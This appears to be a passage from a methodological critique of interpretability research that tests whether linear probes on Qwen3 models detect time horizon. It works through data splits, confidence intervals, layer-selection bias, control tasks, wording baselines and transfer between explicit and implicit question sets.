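Here σ̄² is the average variance of the entries and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula adds 1% of the average variance to the variance in every direction. This makes the matrix invertible and limits how far whitening can stretch a direction that happened to vary little in the sample. In the two-entry example, this addition would change the direction only slightly, to about (1.31, −1.28).

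Mráz and Shenk built both kinds of probe with and without whitening, which gave them four classifiers. For logistic regression, whitening changes which boundaries the penalty favours but doesn't add any new ones. For the difference in means, whitening raised the best accuracy by about three percentage points on both the explicit and the implicit test questions. They still steered with the unwhitened direction because they did not choose their steering method by its accuracy.

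### Splitting the data by question

Each question supplies two activations, one for each answer, which have much in common because the question is the same. Randomly setting aside a fifth of the activations for testing would leave about four in five test activations with their partner in the training set. Both studies avoided this by splitting the questions instead, so both answers to a question were always in the same set.

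The example with two entries shows how the other kind of split can inflate the accuracy. Suppose the training set contains the short-term answer to the first question, (0, 1), and the long-term answer to the second, (5, 3). The difference in means is (5, 2) and the threshold for d · h is 16.5. The probe classifies both test answers correctly, because (3, 1) scores 17, above the threshold, and (2, 3) scores 16, below it.

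If the training set instead contains both answers to the first question, the direction is (3, 0) and the threshold is 1.5 on the first entry. The probe then labels both answers to the second question "long-term" and gets one of them wrong. Training on the second question and testing on the first also gets one of the two answers wrong. So the probe's accuracy on a question it wasn't trained on is 50%, but the split that separates partners makes it look like 100%.

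Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a similar reason for their split, that the probe could otherwise use the shared question text as a shortcut. Shared text can also lower the probe's test accuracy. A probe with thousands of weights may memorize that a particular question went with the label "short-term", and will then tend to get the other example in the pair wrong, because that example always has the opposite label.

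The table compares the two procedures. The counts of activations follow from two answers per question.

| | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Mráz and Shenk |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-32B, thinking disabled |
| Layers | All 36 | 7 of 64, from 24 to 48 |
| Activation | Last token of the answer | Average over the answer, with the last token as a check |
| Training data | 240 implicit questions (480 activations) | 400 explicit questions (800 activations) |
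| Test data from the same set | 60 implicit questions (120 activations) | 100 explicit questions (200 activations) |
| Test data from the other set | Explicit set | 300 implicit questions (600 activations) |
| Probes | Logistic regression | Logistic regression and difference in means, each with and without whitening |

Even with this precaution, the test questions are similar to the training questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose their 60 test questions at random from a set with only ten contrasts, so a probe tested on a question about fixing or building was almost certainly trained on others like it. A stricter split would leave out a whole category, as Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when they tested their probes for location.

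The tests on the other set are more demanding. Mráz and Shenk trained on explicit answers, where a probe can learn to detect time words, and tested on implicit answers written to avoid them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on implicit answers and tested on explicit ones. They also computed their steering vector from the implicit set, because a vector from the explicit set would partly encode differences in vocabulary.

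## What the reported accuracies measure

Accuracy here means the share of test answers that fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold. Guessing would give about 50%. For their best probes, Rios-Sialer and colleagues report 99.2% on implicit questions in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and Mráz and Shenk report 99.0% on explicit questions in Qwen3-32B. Both studies measured these accuracies on held-out questions from the same set as the training data.

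Both tests are small, one with 120 answers and the other with 200, and each reported accuracy comes from the best-performing of several layers. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind is probably somewhat lower.

### Accuracy at different layers

In the 4B model, accuracy on the 120 test answers is about 80% (96 correct) at layer 0, passes 95% (at least 115 correct) around layer 17 and peaks at 99.2% (119 correct) at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model gradually refines a linear representation of time. A gain of at least 19 answers between layer 0 and layer 17 does need an explanation of this sort. But the layers on the plateau above 95% differ by at most four answers, so the test hardly distinguishes layer 26 from its neighbours.

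The paper also uses the plateau as one of four pieces of evidence that layers 17 to 35 are where the model handles temporal preference. The probes add little to this argument because the start of the plateau depends on the accuracy cutoff. A cutoff of 95% puts it around layer 17, and a lower cutoff would put it earlier. The paper's plot marks 70% as the threshold for a strong signal, and every layer passes that.

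High accuracy in these layers is not specific to time either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes to detect how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, and these also reached about 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31. Many properties of a text may be easy for probes to detect at this depth.

For the 32B model, Mráz and Shenk tested no layer before 24, so their results cannot show where accuracy starts to rise. Their best layer was 24 for difference in means, 28 for logistic regression and 32 for both whitened probes. These layers are 38% to 50% of the way through the model, while layer 26 is 72% of the way through the smaller model. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the two studies used different training questions and different ways of reading the activations. Mráz and Shenk call their choice of layers exploratory and do not claim that any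 layer is uniquely best.

A probe can also score almost perfectly when the time horizon accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most without using labels. On the implicit set, the first component accounted for only 2% to 5% of the variance, and plots of the top two components showed no separation between short-term and long-term answers. The probe can still separate them using a direction in which activations vary little overall, as long as the two kinds of answer differ consistently along it.

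### From percentages to counts

A test on 120 answers gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy on all possible questions of the same kind. One way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of test answers, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. For 119 correct answers out of 120, it gives a range from 97.5% to an impossible 100.8%. The Wilson interval runs from 95.4% to 99.9%.

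The table shows the counts and intervals for both studies. Neither paper gives intervals for these accuracies, so those in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column accounts for the choice of the best layer.

| Probe | Best layer | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval | Interval allowing for layer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, logistic regression | 26 | 119 of 120 | 99.2% | 95.4–99.9% | 90.7–99.9% |
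| 32B, logistic regression | 28 | 198 of 200 | 99.0% | 96.4–99.7% | 94.8–99.8% |
| 32B, whitened logistic regression | 32 | 198 of 200 | 99.0% | 96.4–99.7% | 94.8–99.8% |
| 32B, whitened difference in means | 32 | 198 of 200 | 99.0% | 96.4–99.7% | 94.8–99.8% |
| 32B, difference in means | 24 | 192 of 200 | 96.0% | 92.3–98.0% | 90.4–98.4% |

The three-point gap between logistic regression and difference in means is a difference of six answers out of 200. Both probes labeled the same answers, so only those on which they disagreed can show which probe is better. If difference in means also made both of logistic regression's errors, the probes disagreed six times, and logistic regression was right each time. Two equally good probes would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the probes made no errors in common, logistic regression was right on eight of ten disagreements,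 and the corresponding figure is about 11%. Logistic regression is probably a little better on these questions, but this test isn't enough to establish that. The same reasoning applies to the three points that Mráz and Shenk gained by whitening the difference in means.

### Why the ordinary intervals are too narrow

The Wilson formula assumes that the test answers are independent. But the 120 answers come from 60 questions, and the probe's results on the two answers to a question may be correlated. In the worst case, the probe would always get both right or both wrong, and the test would be no more informative than one with 60 answers. With 59 correct out of 60, the interval runs from 91.1% to 99.7%.

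The worst case doesn't quite fit the result, because a single error means the probe classified one answer to that question correctly and the other incorrectly. This happens when something about the question pushes both activations toward the same side of the threshold. If all of the probe's errors were of this type, pairing would hardly affect the interval, but one error is too few to tell whether they are.

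Similarity between questions may matter more. The implicit set has ten contrasts, so the test set contains about six questions for each. A probe that is weak on one contrast would tend to make several errors on it, and the number of errors would depend on how many of that contrast's questions were in the test set. The interval also doesn't account for contrasts missing from the dataset.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the bootstrap to account for pairing in one of their activation patching experiments. They drew 160 pairs at random with replacement, recalculated the average effect, and repeated this 10,000 times to obtain an interval. This method would work poorly for the probe at layer 26 because it can only reuse errors from the original test, and the probe made just one error in 60 questions. About 37% of the random draws would contain no errors, and the interval would be roughly 97.5%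 to 100%.

The reported accuracies also come from a single random split of the questions into training and test sets. A different split would have produced a different probe and test set. Five-fold cross-validation would have divided the 300 questions into five groups of 60 and tested on each group after training on the other four. This would have given 600 test answers instead of 120 and shown how much the accuracy varies from group to group.

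### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe 99.2% as the best test accuracy among the 36 layers, and they do not mention a separate set of questions for choosing the layer. Mráz and Shenk state that each figure in their table is the best accuracy among their seven layers. Both teams seem to have used the same test answers to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy. This favours layers that happened to do well on those answers.

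Suppose each of the 19 probes at layers 17 to 35 had a true accuracy of 97%. Each would have about a 12% chance of getting at least 119 of 120 answers right. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one probe did so would be about 92%. Reporting only that probe's result would overstate its accuracy by about two points.

The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. The size of the bias depends on how much these mistakes overlap, which neither paper reports.

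A validation set would remove the bias. The researchers could train on 180 questions, choose the layer with the best accuracy on another 60, and test only that layer on the remaining 60. They might well choose a layer other than 26. The final accuracy would be a fair estimate for the chosen layer, although the probe would have fewer training examples.

Another option is to keep the existing test and widen the intervals. The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% risk of error by the number of layers. For 36 layers, z rises from 1.96 to about 3.2, and the lower limit for the 4B probe drops from 95.4% to 90.7%. This correction is valid however much the layers' mistakes overlap, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary when they overlap a lot. It also doesn't account for the pairing of answers.

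None of this casts doubt on the finding that the probes do much better than chance, since even 90.7% is far above 50%. It matters for claims about a particular layer, such as Rios-Sialer and colleagues' claim that the best layer for probing differs from the best layers for steering.

Switching to the last token of the answer gained about seven correct answers out of 120 and may have added a little to the bias. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had a good reason for the switch that did not depend on the score. But if they had kept whichever token scored higher on the test questions, that would have been another choice based on the test data.

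### The margin above chance

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the signal is 52.3 percentage points above chance. Since the probe's accuracy was 99.2%, they seem to have compared it with a control that scored 46.9%. The baseline can't have been 50%, because even a perfect probe would beat that by only 50 points.

The control was probably the set of probes they trained on shuffled labels, which they describe as approximately 50% accurate at every layer. A score slightly below 50% could result from shuffling all 600 labels before splitting the data. If the training set then had slightly too many "long-term" labels, the test set would have slightly too few, and probes that leaned toward the more common training label would be wrong more than half the time. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the result, but the margin over guessing is 49.2 percentage points.

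### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the probe direction. Other measures ignore the threshold, and they can give very different results for the same probe. Suppose that a probe gives the answers to three questions these scores, where a positive score means "long-term":

| Question | Short-term answer | Long-term answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
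| 3 | −5 | −1 |

The probe labels four of the six answers correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. It mislabels the short-term answer to question 2 and the long-term answer to question 3.

Within-pair ranking is the share of questions for which the long-term answer scores higher than the short-term one. Here it is 100%, because the order is right for all three questions. The measure is useful when the probe will compare two known options, but it is a poor guide to how well the probe would do on a single text.

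The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, compares answers across questions. The ROC curve plots the share of long-term answers that the probe labels "long-term" against the share of short-term answers that it labels "long-term", for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random long-term answer scores higher than a random short-term one. The example has nine such pairs, and the long-term answer scores higher in eight of them. The exception is the pair made up of the long-term answer to question 3, which scores −1, and the short-term answer to question 2, which scores 1. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

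Both papers measure their probes by accuracy. For the 4B probe at layer 26, other measures would give similar results. It made only one error in 120, so it must have ranked at least 59 of the 60 pairs correctly, and its AUROC must be at least 0.983. The measures can differ much more when accuracy is lower, as with the 77.0% that Mráz and Shenk report for their difference-in-means probe on the implicit set. A change in the type of text can shift all the scores up or down, which would lower the accuracy even if the probe still ranked nearly all the answers correctly. Moving the threshold would fix that problem, but it would not help if the ranking itself had become worse. Reporting the AUROC alongside the accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

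A logistic regression probe is calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives a 73% probability of being long-term, about 73% are. Doubling every score in the table would make the probe more confident, raising a probability of 73% to 88%, for example, without changing its accuracy, ranking or AUROC. So a 99% accurate probe may still produce misleading probabilities, which matters to anyone who uses them to decide which texts to examine more closely. Difference in means produces only a score, which a researcher would have to convert into a probability separately.

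### When long-term text is rare

In both studies, exactly half of the test answers are long-term. A probe that monitors a model in use might encounter a very different mix. Suppose that only 1% of texts are long-term, and that the probe raises an alarm whenever it detects one. If it is right 99% of the time on each kind of text, then among 10,000 texts:

- 100 are long-term, and the probe raises an alarm for 99 of them.
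- 9,900 are short-term, and the probe raises a false alarm for 1% of them, which is also 99.

Half of the 198 alarms are false. The overall accuracy is still 99%, but a probe that never raised an alarm would also be 99% accurate.

Small differences in accuracy greatly change the share of alarms that are false. The ordinary interval for the 4B probe's accuracy runs from 95.4% to 99.9%. If the probe were right 95.4% of the time on each kind of text, about 83% of its alarms would be false. At 99.9%, about 9% would be false.

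The error rate on short-term text matters most here, and the 4B test included only 60 short-term answers. Even if the probe labeled all 60 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would include error rates up to 6%. To keep false alarms to a tenth of all alarms in this example, the probe could mislabel no more than about 0.11% of short-term texts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, a researcher would need to test the probe on about 2,700 short-term texts and find no errors.

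The probe's probabilities also need adjusting when the mix of short-term and long-term texts differs from the training mix. Training on equal numbers of each builds even starting odds into the probe. If it is calibrated on such data and gives a text a 99% probability of being long-term, the odds are 99 to 1. When only 1% of texts are long-term, those odds must be divided by 99, which makes them even, so the correct probability is 50%. A researcher can make this correction by subtracting ln 99 (about 4.6) from the constant b. The probe will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more long-term texts. The correction assumes that texts of each kind resemble the training examples, but those are one-sentence answers to questions about roadmaps and organizational focus, which may not resemble what a model reads and writes in use.

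## Whether wording alone explains the accuracy

A probe could label 119 of 120 answers correctly without responding to their time horizon. It could instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but is not the property the researchers want to detect.

In the explicit set, the word "years" could explain the accuracy. Each of the two papers prints one explicit question, and "years" appears in both long-term answers but in neither short-term answer. A rule that checks for this word would label all four answers correctly, but it would mislabel "A plumber with 20 years of experience can fix the leak tonight" as long-term.

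Other shortcuts, such as word length, are harder to notice. Each paper also prints one implicit question, which brings the total to four pairs of answers. The long-term answer is longer in only two of the four, so answer length looks like a poor shortcut. But the long-term answer uses longer words on average in three of the pairs, and the averages are about equal in the fourth. Four pairs are too few to show whether this holds in the full sets, but anyone with the data could check quickly.

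A word that predicts the label can be legitimate evidence for it. "Firefighting", in the office sense, describes short-term work, and a model has to start from the words to understand a sentence. The important question is whether the probe responds to anything beyond individual words. If it does, it might still correctly label a plan to rebuild a town's firefighting service over a generation as long-term.

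### High accuracy at layer 0

The 4B probe that Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained at layer 0 was already about 80% accurate (ordinary 95% interval, 72% to 86%), although the implicit answers were not supposed to contain time words.

"Layer 0" can mean the input to the first layer or its output, depending on how the software numbers the layers. If it is the input, the activation at the last token represents only that token, so the probe labeled four out of five new answers correctly from their final word or word piece. If it is the output, one attention step may have added information from earlier words, and one MLP has transformed the result. In both cases the model has done little to interpret the sentence, so most of this accuracy probably comes from vocabulary.

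The rise in accuracy to 99.2% at layer 26 shows that later layers add useful information. That information could be a representation of time, but it could also be the wording of more of the answer. A probe at layer 0 has access to one word or a rough mixture of several. Over many layers, attention brings information about the rest of the answer to the last token, so a probe at layer 26 may have access to clues from the whole answer.

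In *What, Where, and How* (2026), probes for 24 programming constructs that a single keyword identifies, such as "import" and "while", were 97.6% to 99.7% accurate at every layer of a 28-layer Qwen model. The implicit set is evidently harder, since the accuracy of its probes climbs by 19 points. Several weaker clues spread across an answer could still produce that climb.

Vocabulary has a stronger effect in the explicit set. Its short-term and long-term answers formed separate clusters in principal component plots of the activations, while those of the implicit set did not. The first component of the explicit set's activations already accounted for 9.5% of the variance at layer 0. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the separation to surface vocabulary. Removing the time words therefore removed the most obvious clue, but the 80% accuracy at layer 0 suggests that others remained.

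### What shuffled labels rule out

The ten shuffled-label probes at each layer scored about 50%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude from this control that the signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept" and reflects genuine temporal structure.

The shuffled-label control does not show whether the probe detects the time horizon or only the wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. Suppose that every long-term answer contained the word "development" and no short-term answer did. A probe that detected only this word would score 100% with the real labels. After shuffling, about half of the answers with "development" would be labeled "short-term", and the probe would score about 50%. A probe that detected the time horizon would get the same two scores.

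A result near 50% was also close to guaranteed, because nothing in the activations predicts random test labels, so any classifier will be right about half the time. One shuffled probe might score 45% or 55% on 120 answers by luck, which is a good reason to train ten. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar control for networks trained on sequence tasks such as parity. Over ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network, the average control accuracy for parity stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the probes with real labels reached at least 99.97%.

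Shuffling the labels can reveal a fault in the procedure. If some test activations had also been in the training set, a probe with 2,560 weights could have memorized their random labels, and the control would have scored well above 50%. It didn't, so that kind of overfitting does not explain the 99.2% accuracy.

The control uses the trained model throughout, so the word "learned" in the conclusion needs separate evidence from a comparison with an untrained model. Alain and Bengio found that random layers made handwritten digits easier to classify, which shows that this comparison can matter.

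### Random labels that a probe can memorize

A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that helps on the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that a probe can learn. They studied probes that use activations from ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so "table" might always be tagged as a verb.

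A probe that recognizes "table" from the training sentences can give it the correct random tag in a test sentence. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well the probe can memorize labels word by word. Hewitt and Liang subtract it from the accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
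| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe did slightly better on layer 1 than on layer 2, but it was also better at memorizing random tags on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read in the first layer. By the same reasoning, a short-term/long-term probe probably depends most on individual words at layer 0.

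Later descriptions of control tasks sometimes leave out the rule that each word keeps its label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. On that description, the shuffled-label control would count as a control task, and the 4B probe would have a selectivity of about 49 points. But memorizing words doesn't help a probe predict shuffled labels, so the real probe may rely on memorized words despite the 49-point gap. Even in a proper control task, a probe with high selectivity could use a word-based shortcut, such as tagging "table" as a noun only because the word is nearly always a noun.

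*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one fixed tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a probing method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a high control score need not come from the probe, because the model's activations may already contain what the control task requires.

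This second objection matters less here because the suspected shortcut is word identity in the activations. A researcher could assign a random label to each distinct final word in the explicit answers, such as "years", "days" or "quarter", and measure how well a probe learns the labels. The implicit set is less suitable because few of its final words are likely to recur, and a probe can only guess the labels of words it has not seen in training.

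Another kind of control preserves a suspected shortcut and removes other information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early activations than with late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

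The same method would work for word length. Suppose 70% of the answers with longer words are long-term, 30% of those with shorter words are, and the two groups are the same size. Shuffling the labels within each group preserves these shares, so a probe that detects word length would still score about 70% on the shuffled labels. If the real probe scored 99% on the original labels, the other 29 points would have to come from something other than word length.

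### Classifiers that receive only the words

A text-only baseline is a more direct test of wording. The researcher trains a classifier on the same answers and labels, with the same split between training and test questions, but without the model's activations. Several versions are possible, and they answer different questions:

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | What a score near 99% would mean |
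|---|---|---|
| Word counts | How often each word occurs in the answer | Vocabulary is enough to separate the answers |
| Sentence embedding | A vector that a separate model produces to summarise the answer | A general summary of the meaning is enough, and nothing specific to Qwen3 is needed |
| Untrained model | Activations from the same network with random weights | The network's structure passes on enough information without any training |

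The untrained model serves the same purpose as a text-only baseline, though it isn't strictly text-only. Its activations carry information about the words but nothing learned about their meaning.

Word counts are the easiest baseline to beat. If "troubleshooting" appears in the training answers and "debugging" only in the test answers, a classifier based on counts treats them as unrelated. A trained language model represents related words similarly, so a probe can use these similarities to beat word counts without relying on any representation of time. A sentence embedding also captures these similarities, so it is a harder baseline.

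If the sentence embedding matched the probe's accuracy, the probe could still have detected the text horizon, since the horizon is part of a sentence's meaning. But a model with no part in Qwen3's choices would have separated the answers equally well.

Studies of other properties have compared probes with predictions from wording alone. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tests whether a language model plans a drawing's layout before writing the code for it. A prompt such as "a house on a hill" already suggests where the shapes will go, so a probe that predicts the layout might be detecting only the prompt's wording. To check this, the study fits the same regression to weighted word counts of the prompt. In all eight models, the activations predicted the layout better than the word counts did, raising the share of variation explained by an average of 0.164. The study chose the layer, token and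 regression penalty using only training data, and refitted the word-count baseline for each split.

A probe may also do no better than a simple baseline. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations to predict tokens several places ahead in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a baseline based only on token frequency, at every layer of all three models. Without that baseline, the probes' accuracy might have looked like evidence of planning.

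The volunteer project linked to Shenk's code repository ran into a similar problem. *What is temporal awareness?*, an undated introduction to the project, describes a test that looked for signs of planning while a model wrote code. The function's name and inputs predicted the outcome as well as the model's activations did. This is plausible, because much of the code for a function called "sort_names" that takes a list can be guessed from its name and input.

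The project responded by adopting what it calls a "baseline staircase" for every probe. The introduction doesn't list the steps, but the name suggests a series of increasingly informative baselines, perhaps from guessing through text length and word counts to sentence embeddings. The activations would add something only if the probe did better than the most informative baseline. The code-writing test appears to have no published report, so its sample size and accuracies are unknown.

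Neither Rios-Sialer and colleagues nor Mráz and Shenk report a text-only baseline for their short-term/long-term probes. This is the biggest gap in the evidence about wording, and it would be easy to fill, since fitting logistic regression to the word counts of 600 short answers takes seconds on a laptop. If that baseline scored 97% on the implicit set, the 4B probe's 99.2% would be hardly better than using vocabulary alone, whereas a score of 65% would mean that individual words, at least, could not explain the probe's accuracy.

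The project's results page, *Can we read a model's sense of time?*, proposes another way to look for keywords: scoring each token by how strongly it pulls toward short-term or long-term. The page gives "Take the guaranteed payout today instead of investing for decades" only as an illustration, but the sentence would make a good test because it recommends the sooner reward and ends with a word for a long time. A probe that detects such words would probably label it "long-term".

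### Transfer between the explicit and implicit sets

The best published evidence against a simple word shortcut comes from testing each probe on the set it was not trained on. The table shows the accuracies:

| Model and probe | Training set | Test questions from the same set | Other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, logistic regression | Implicit | 99.2% | Above 95% |
| 32B, logistic regression | Explicit | 99.0% | 83.5% |
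| 32B, whitened logistic regression | Explicit | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| 32B, whitened difference in means | Explicit | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| 32B, difference in means | Explicit | 96.0% | 77.0% |

A 32B probe that responded only to time words would score about 50% on the implicit answers, which contain none. Even the lowest result was 77.0% (462 of 600 correct), with a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 80.2%. Mráz and Shenk's probes therefore can't be responding only to time words. They may still rely partly on them, which would explain why accuracy fell by 15 to 19 points when these words were missing.

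Accuracy is likely to fall in this way whenever the training data contain one very reliable clue. Once "years" and "days" separate nearly all the training answers, weaker clues do little to improve the fit of logistic regression, and the penalty on large weights works against adding them. Difference in means weights most heavily whatever differs most between the two averages, and in the explicit set much of that difference comes from the time words. Little in either method favors a direction that also works without those words.

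Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. If the automatic checks removed every time word, their probe had none to learn from, yet it labeled more than 95% of the explicit answers correctly at layer 26. They take this as confirmation that the probe direction captures "a genuine temporal concept" rather than one dataset's vocabulary.

The result shows that the probe had not merely learned words peculiar to the implicit set. But explicit answers contain clues besides their time words. Without the time words, the two answers about innovation are "Products we can ship" and "Technologies that matter". A probe that had learned to associate shipping and fixing with "short-term" could label both correctly while ignoring "this quarter" and "20 years". Transfer from implicit to explicit is therefore easier than the reverse, because explicit answers give a probe two kinds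 of clue and implicit answers give it only one. Claude also wrote both sets, and it may describe long-term options in similar language whether or not it mentions a date.

The results at other layers strengthen this doubt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that accuracy on the explicit set closely follows accuracy on the implicit set across all 36 layers. This includes layer 0, where the probe was about 80% accurate even though the activations there contain little beyond vocabulary. If a probe at layer 0 can transfer to the explicit set, transfer doesn't require a representation of time. Similar words in the two sets may be enough, at least for most of the answers.

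One way to find out is to delete the time phrases from the explicit answers and test the 4B probe again. If it still labeled about 95% correctly, the time phrases contribute little. A large drop in accuracy would show that the probe responds to stated times it never saw in training, which would be much better evidence for a general representation of time horizon.

The two studies differ in model size, the direction of transfer, the activation the probe reads and the number of training examples. Any of these could explain the gap between 95% and 83.5%, so the table doesn't show that the smaller model represents time horizon better, or that implicit questions make better training data. A clean comparison would use the same questions and the same kind of probe in both models, and test transfer in both directions.

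The 32B figures may also be slightly too high, because Mráz and Shenk report the best layer separately for each test set. The difference-in-means probe reached 96.0% on explicit answers at layer 24 and 77.0% on implicit answers at layer 32. A user who chose layer 24 for its accuracy on explicit answers would get at most 77.0% on implicit ones.

### A shifted threshold can look like lost information

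Part of the fall in accuracy for the 32B model could come from a shift in all the scores, which can lower accuracy even when the ranking stays the same. In the two-entry example, the difference-in-means probe compared the first entry with a threshold of 2.5 and labeled all four answers correctly.

Suppose that another set has the same answers, except that the first entry of every activation is lower by 2:

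| Question | Short-term answer | Long-term answer | Labels with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | Short-term, short-term |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | Short-term, long-term |

The probe now misclassifies the long-term answer to question 1, so its accuracy is 75%. But the long-term answer still scores 3 points higher than the short-term one in both pairs, as before. Each long-term answer also scores higher than the short-term answer to the other question, so the AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold from 2.5 to 0.5 restores the accuracy to 100%.

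Something similar could happen between the explicit and implicit sets. Only the explicit answers contain numbers and units of time, so Mráz and Shenk's averages over whole answers will differ between the sets for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are short-term or long-term. If part of that difference lies along the probe direction, it shifts all the implicit scores in the same direction.

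The types of error would reveal such a shift. The difference-in-means probe made 138 errors on the implicit set. If all of them were long-term answers labeled "short-term", the probe labeled every short-term answer correctly but only 162 of the 300 long-term ones, which would point to a threshold that is too high. An even split between the two types of error would suggest that the scores of the two groups overlap and that no threshold could do much better. Mráz and Shenk do not report how many errors were of each type.

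The threshold might also explain why logistic regression transferred better than difference in means, by 39 answers out of 600, since the two probes differ in threshold as well as direction. To compare the directions alone, a researcher could choose a new threshold for each probe on half of the implicit questions and measure accuracy on the rest. If both kinds of answer are equally common, she could also set the threshold at the average score, which requires no labels. In the example, the average of the first entries is 0.5, the threshold that restores 100% accuracy.

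### Changing only the delay

A better set of test questions would separate wording from time horizon by design. One candidate is the set of goals that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used for classification, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef. Both goals in a pair belong to the same area of life. Every prompt has 34 tokens and contains no time words, so a probe cannot use length or time words as a shortcut.

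But the researchers acknowledge that the long-term goals share a vocabulary of achievement. When asked directly, the model classified "catalog moon lore from old hill folk" as a short-term goal, although this would take years, perhaps because the phrase contains no word like "top" or "master". A probe trained on the implicit set might do well on the chef example and badly on the moon lore example, which would suggest that it too depends on such words.

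For stated delays, a researcher can change only the time in a sentence. "Products we can ship in 3 months" and "Products we can ship in 300 months" have the same verb, tone and final word. The probe reads the 4B model's activations at the last token, so any difference between the two must come from the number through attention. If layer 0 is the input to the first layer, the activations there are identical and the probe can do no better than chance, which makes layer 0 a useful check on the procedure.

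Changing only the number would leave a new shortcut, because the larger number would always mean the longer delay. Changing only the unit would do the same for words such as "years". The set therefore needs pairs in which each of these rules fails:

| Shorter delay | Longer delay | Choosing the larger number | Choosing the larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 300 months | Right | No difference |
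| 20 days | 20 years | No difference | Right |
| 90 days | 2 years | Wrong | Right |
| 2 years | 600 weeks | Right | Wrong |

Six hundred weeks is about eleven and a half years. To rank all four kinds of pair correctly, a probe needs information about the number and the unit together, which amounts to information about the delay. A word-count classifier trained on the original sets would not have that information.

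The researcher should score these pairs by ranking, since unusual phrases like "600 weeks" may shift the threshold. She should also report each kind of pair separately, because a probe that follows the unit would rank nearly all of the "90 days" pairs correctly and nearly all of the "600 weeks" pairs incorrectly, giving an average of about 50%. With 100 pairs of each kind, guessing would usually rank between 40 and 60 of each kind correctly.

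The 32B probes learned from explicit answers, so they might well rank the pairs by the unit of time. The 4B probe is more interesting because its training answers were meant to contain no stated times. If it ranked all four kinds of pair correctly, neither keywords nor the contrast between shipping products and developing technologies could explain the result. If it ranked them at chance while labeling more than 95% of the ordinary explicit answers correctly, its success on those answers must have come from the words around the dates.

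## Urgency, abstraction and risk as alternative explanations

A probe that doesn't depend on particular words could still be detecting something other than time. People who plan far ahead tend to do so calmly and in general terms, so a probe trained on their plans might detect the calm or the generality, whatever words they use.

### One pair of answers, several differences

Mráz and Shenk's implicit question about a system failure is a good example. The short-term answer is "containing the spreading damage before it escalates" and the long-term answer is "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence". The answers differ in horizon, since containing the damage might take hours and a redesign might take months. They also differ in other ways:

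- Urgency: spreading damage needs attention at once, while a redesign can wait for a meeting.
- Abstraction: the damage is a particular event, while "architecture" and "recurrence" are general ideas.
- Framing: containment reacts to a failure that has already happened, while the redesign is meant to prevent future ones.

A probe that detected any one of these differences would label both answers correctly. Mráz and Shenk say the pattern is common in their implicit set, where long-term answers are often more systemic, preventive and abstract, and short-term answers are often more local, reactive and operational.

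Rios-Sialer and colleagues built similar contrasts into their implicit set on purpose. Each of its ten categories suggests at least one rival explanation:

| Short-term side | Long-term side | Main rival to horizon |
|---|---|---|
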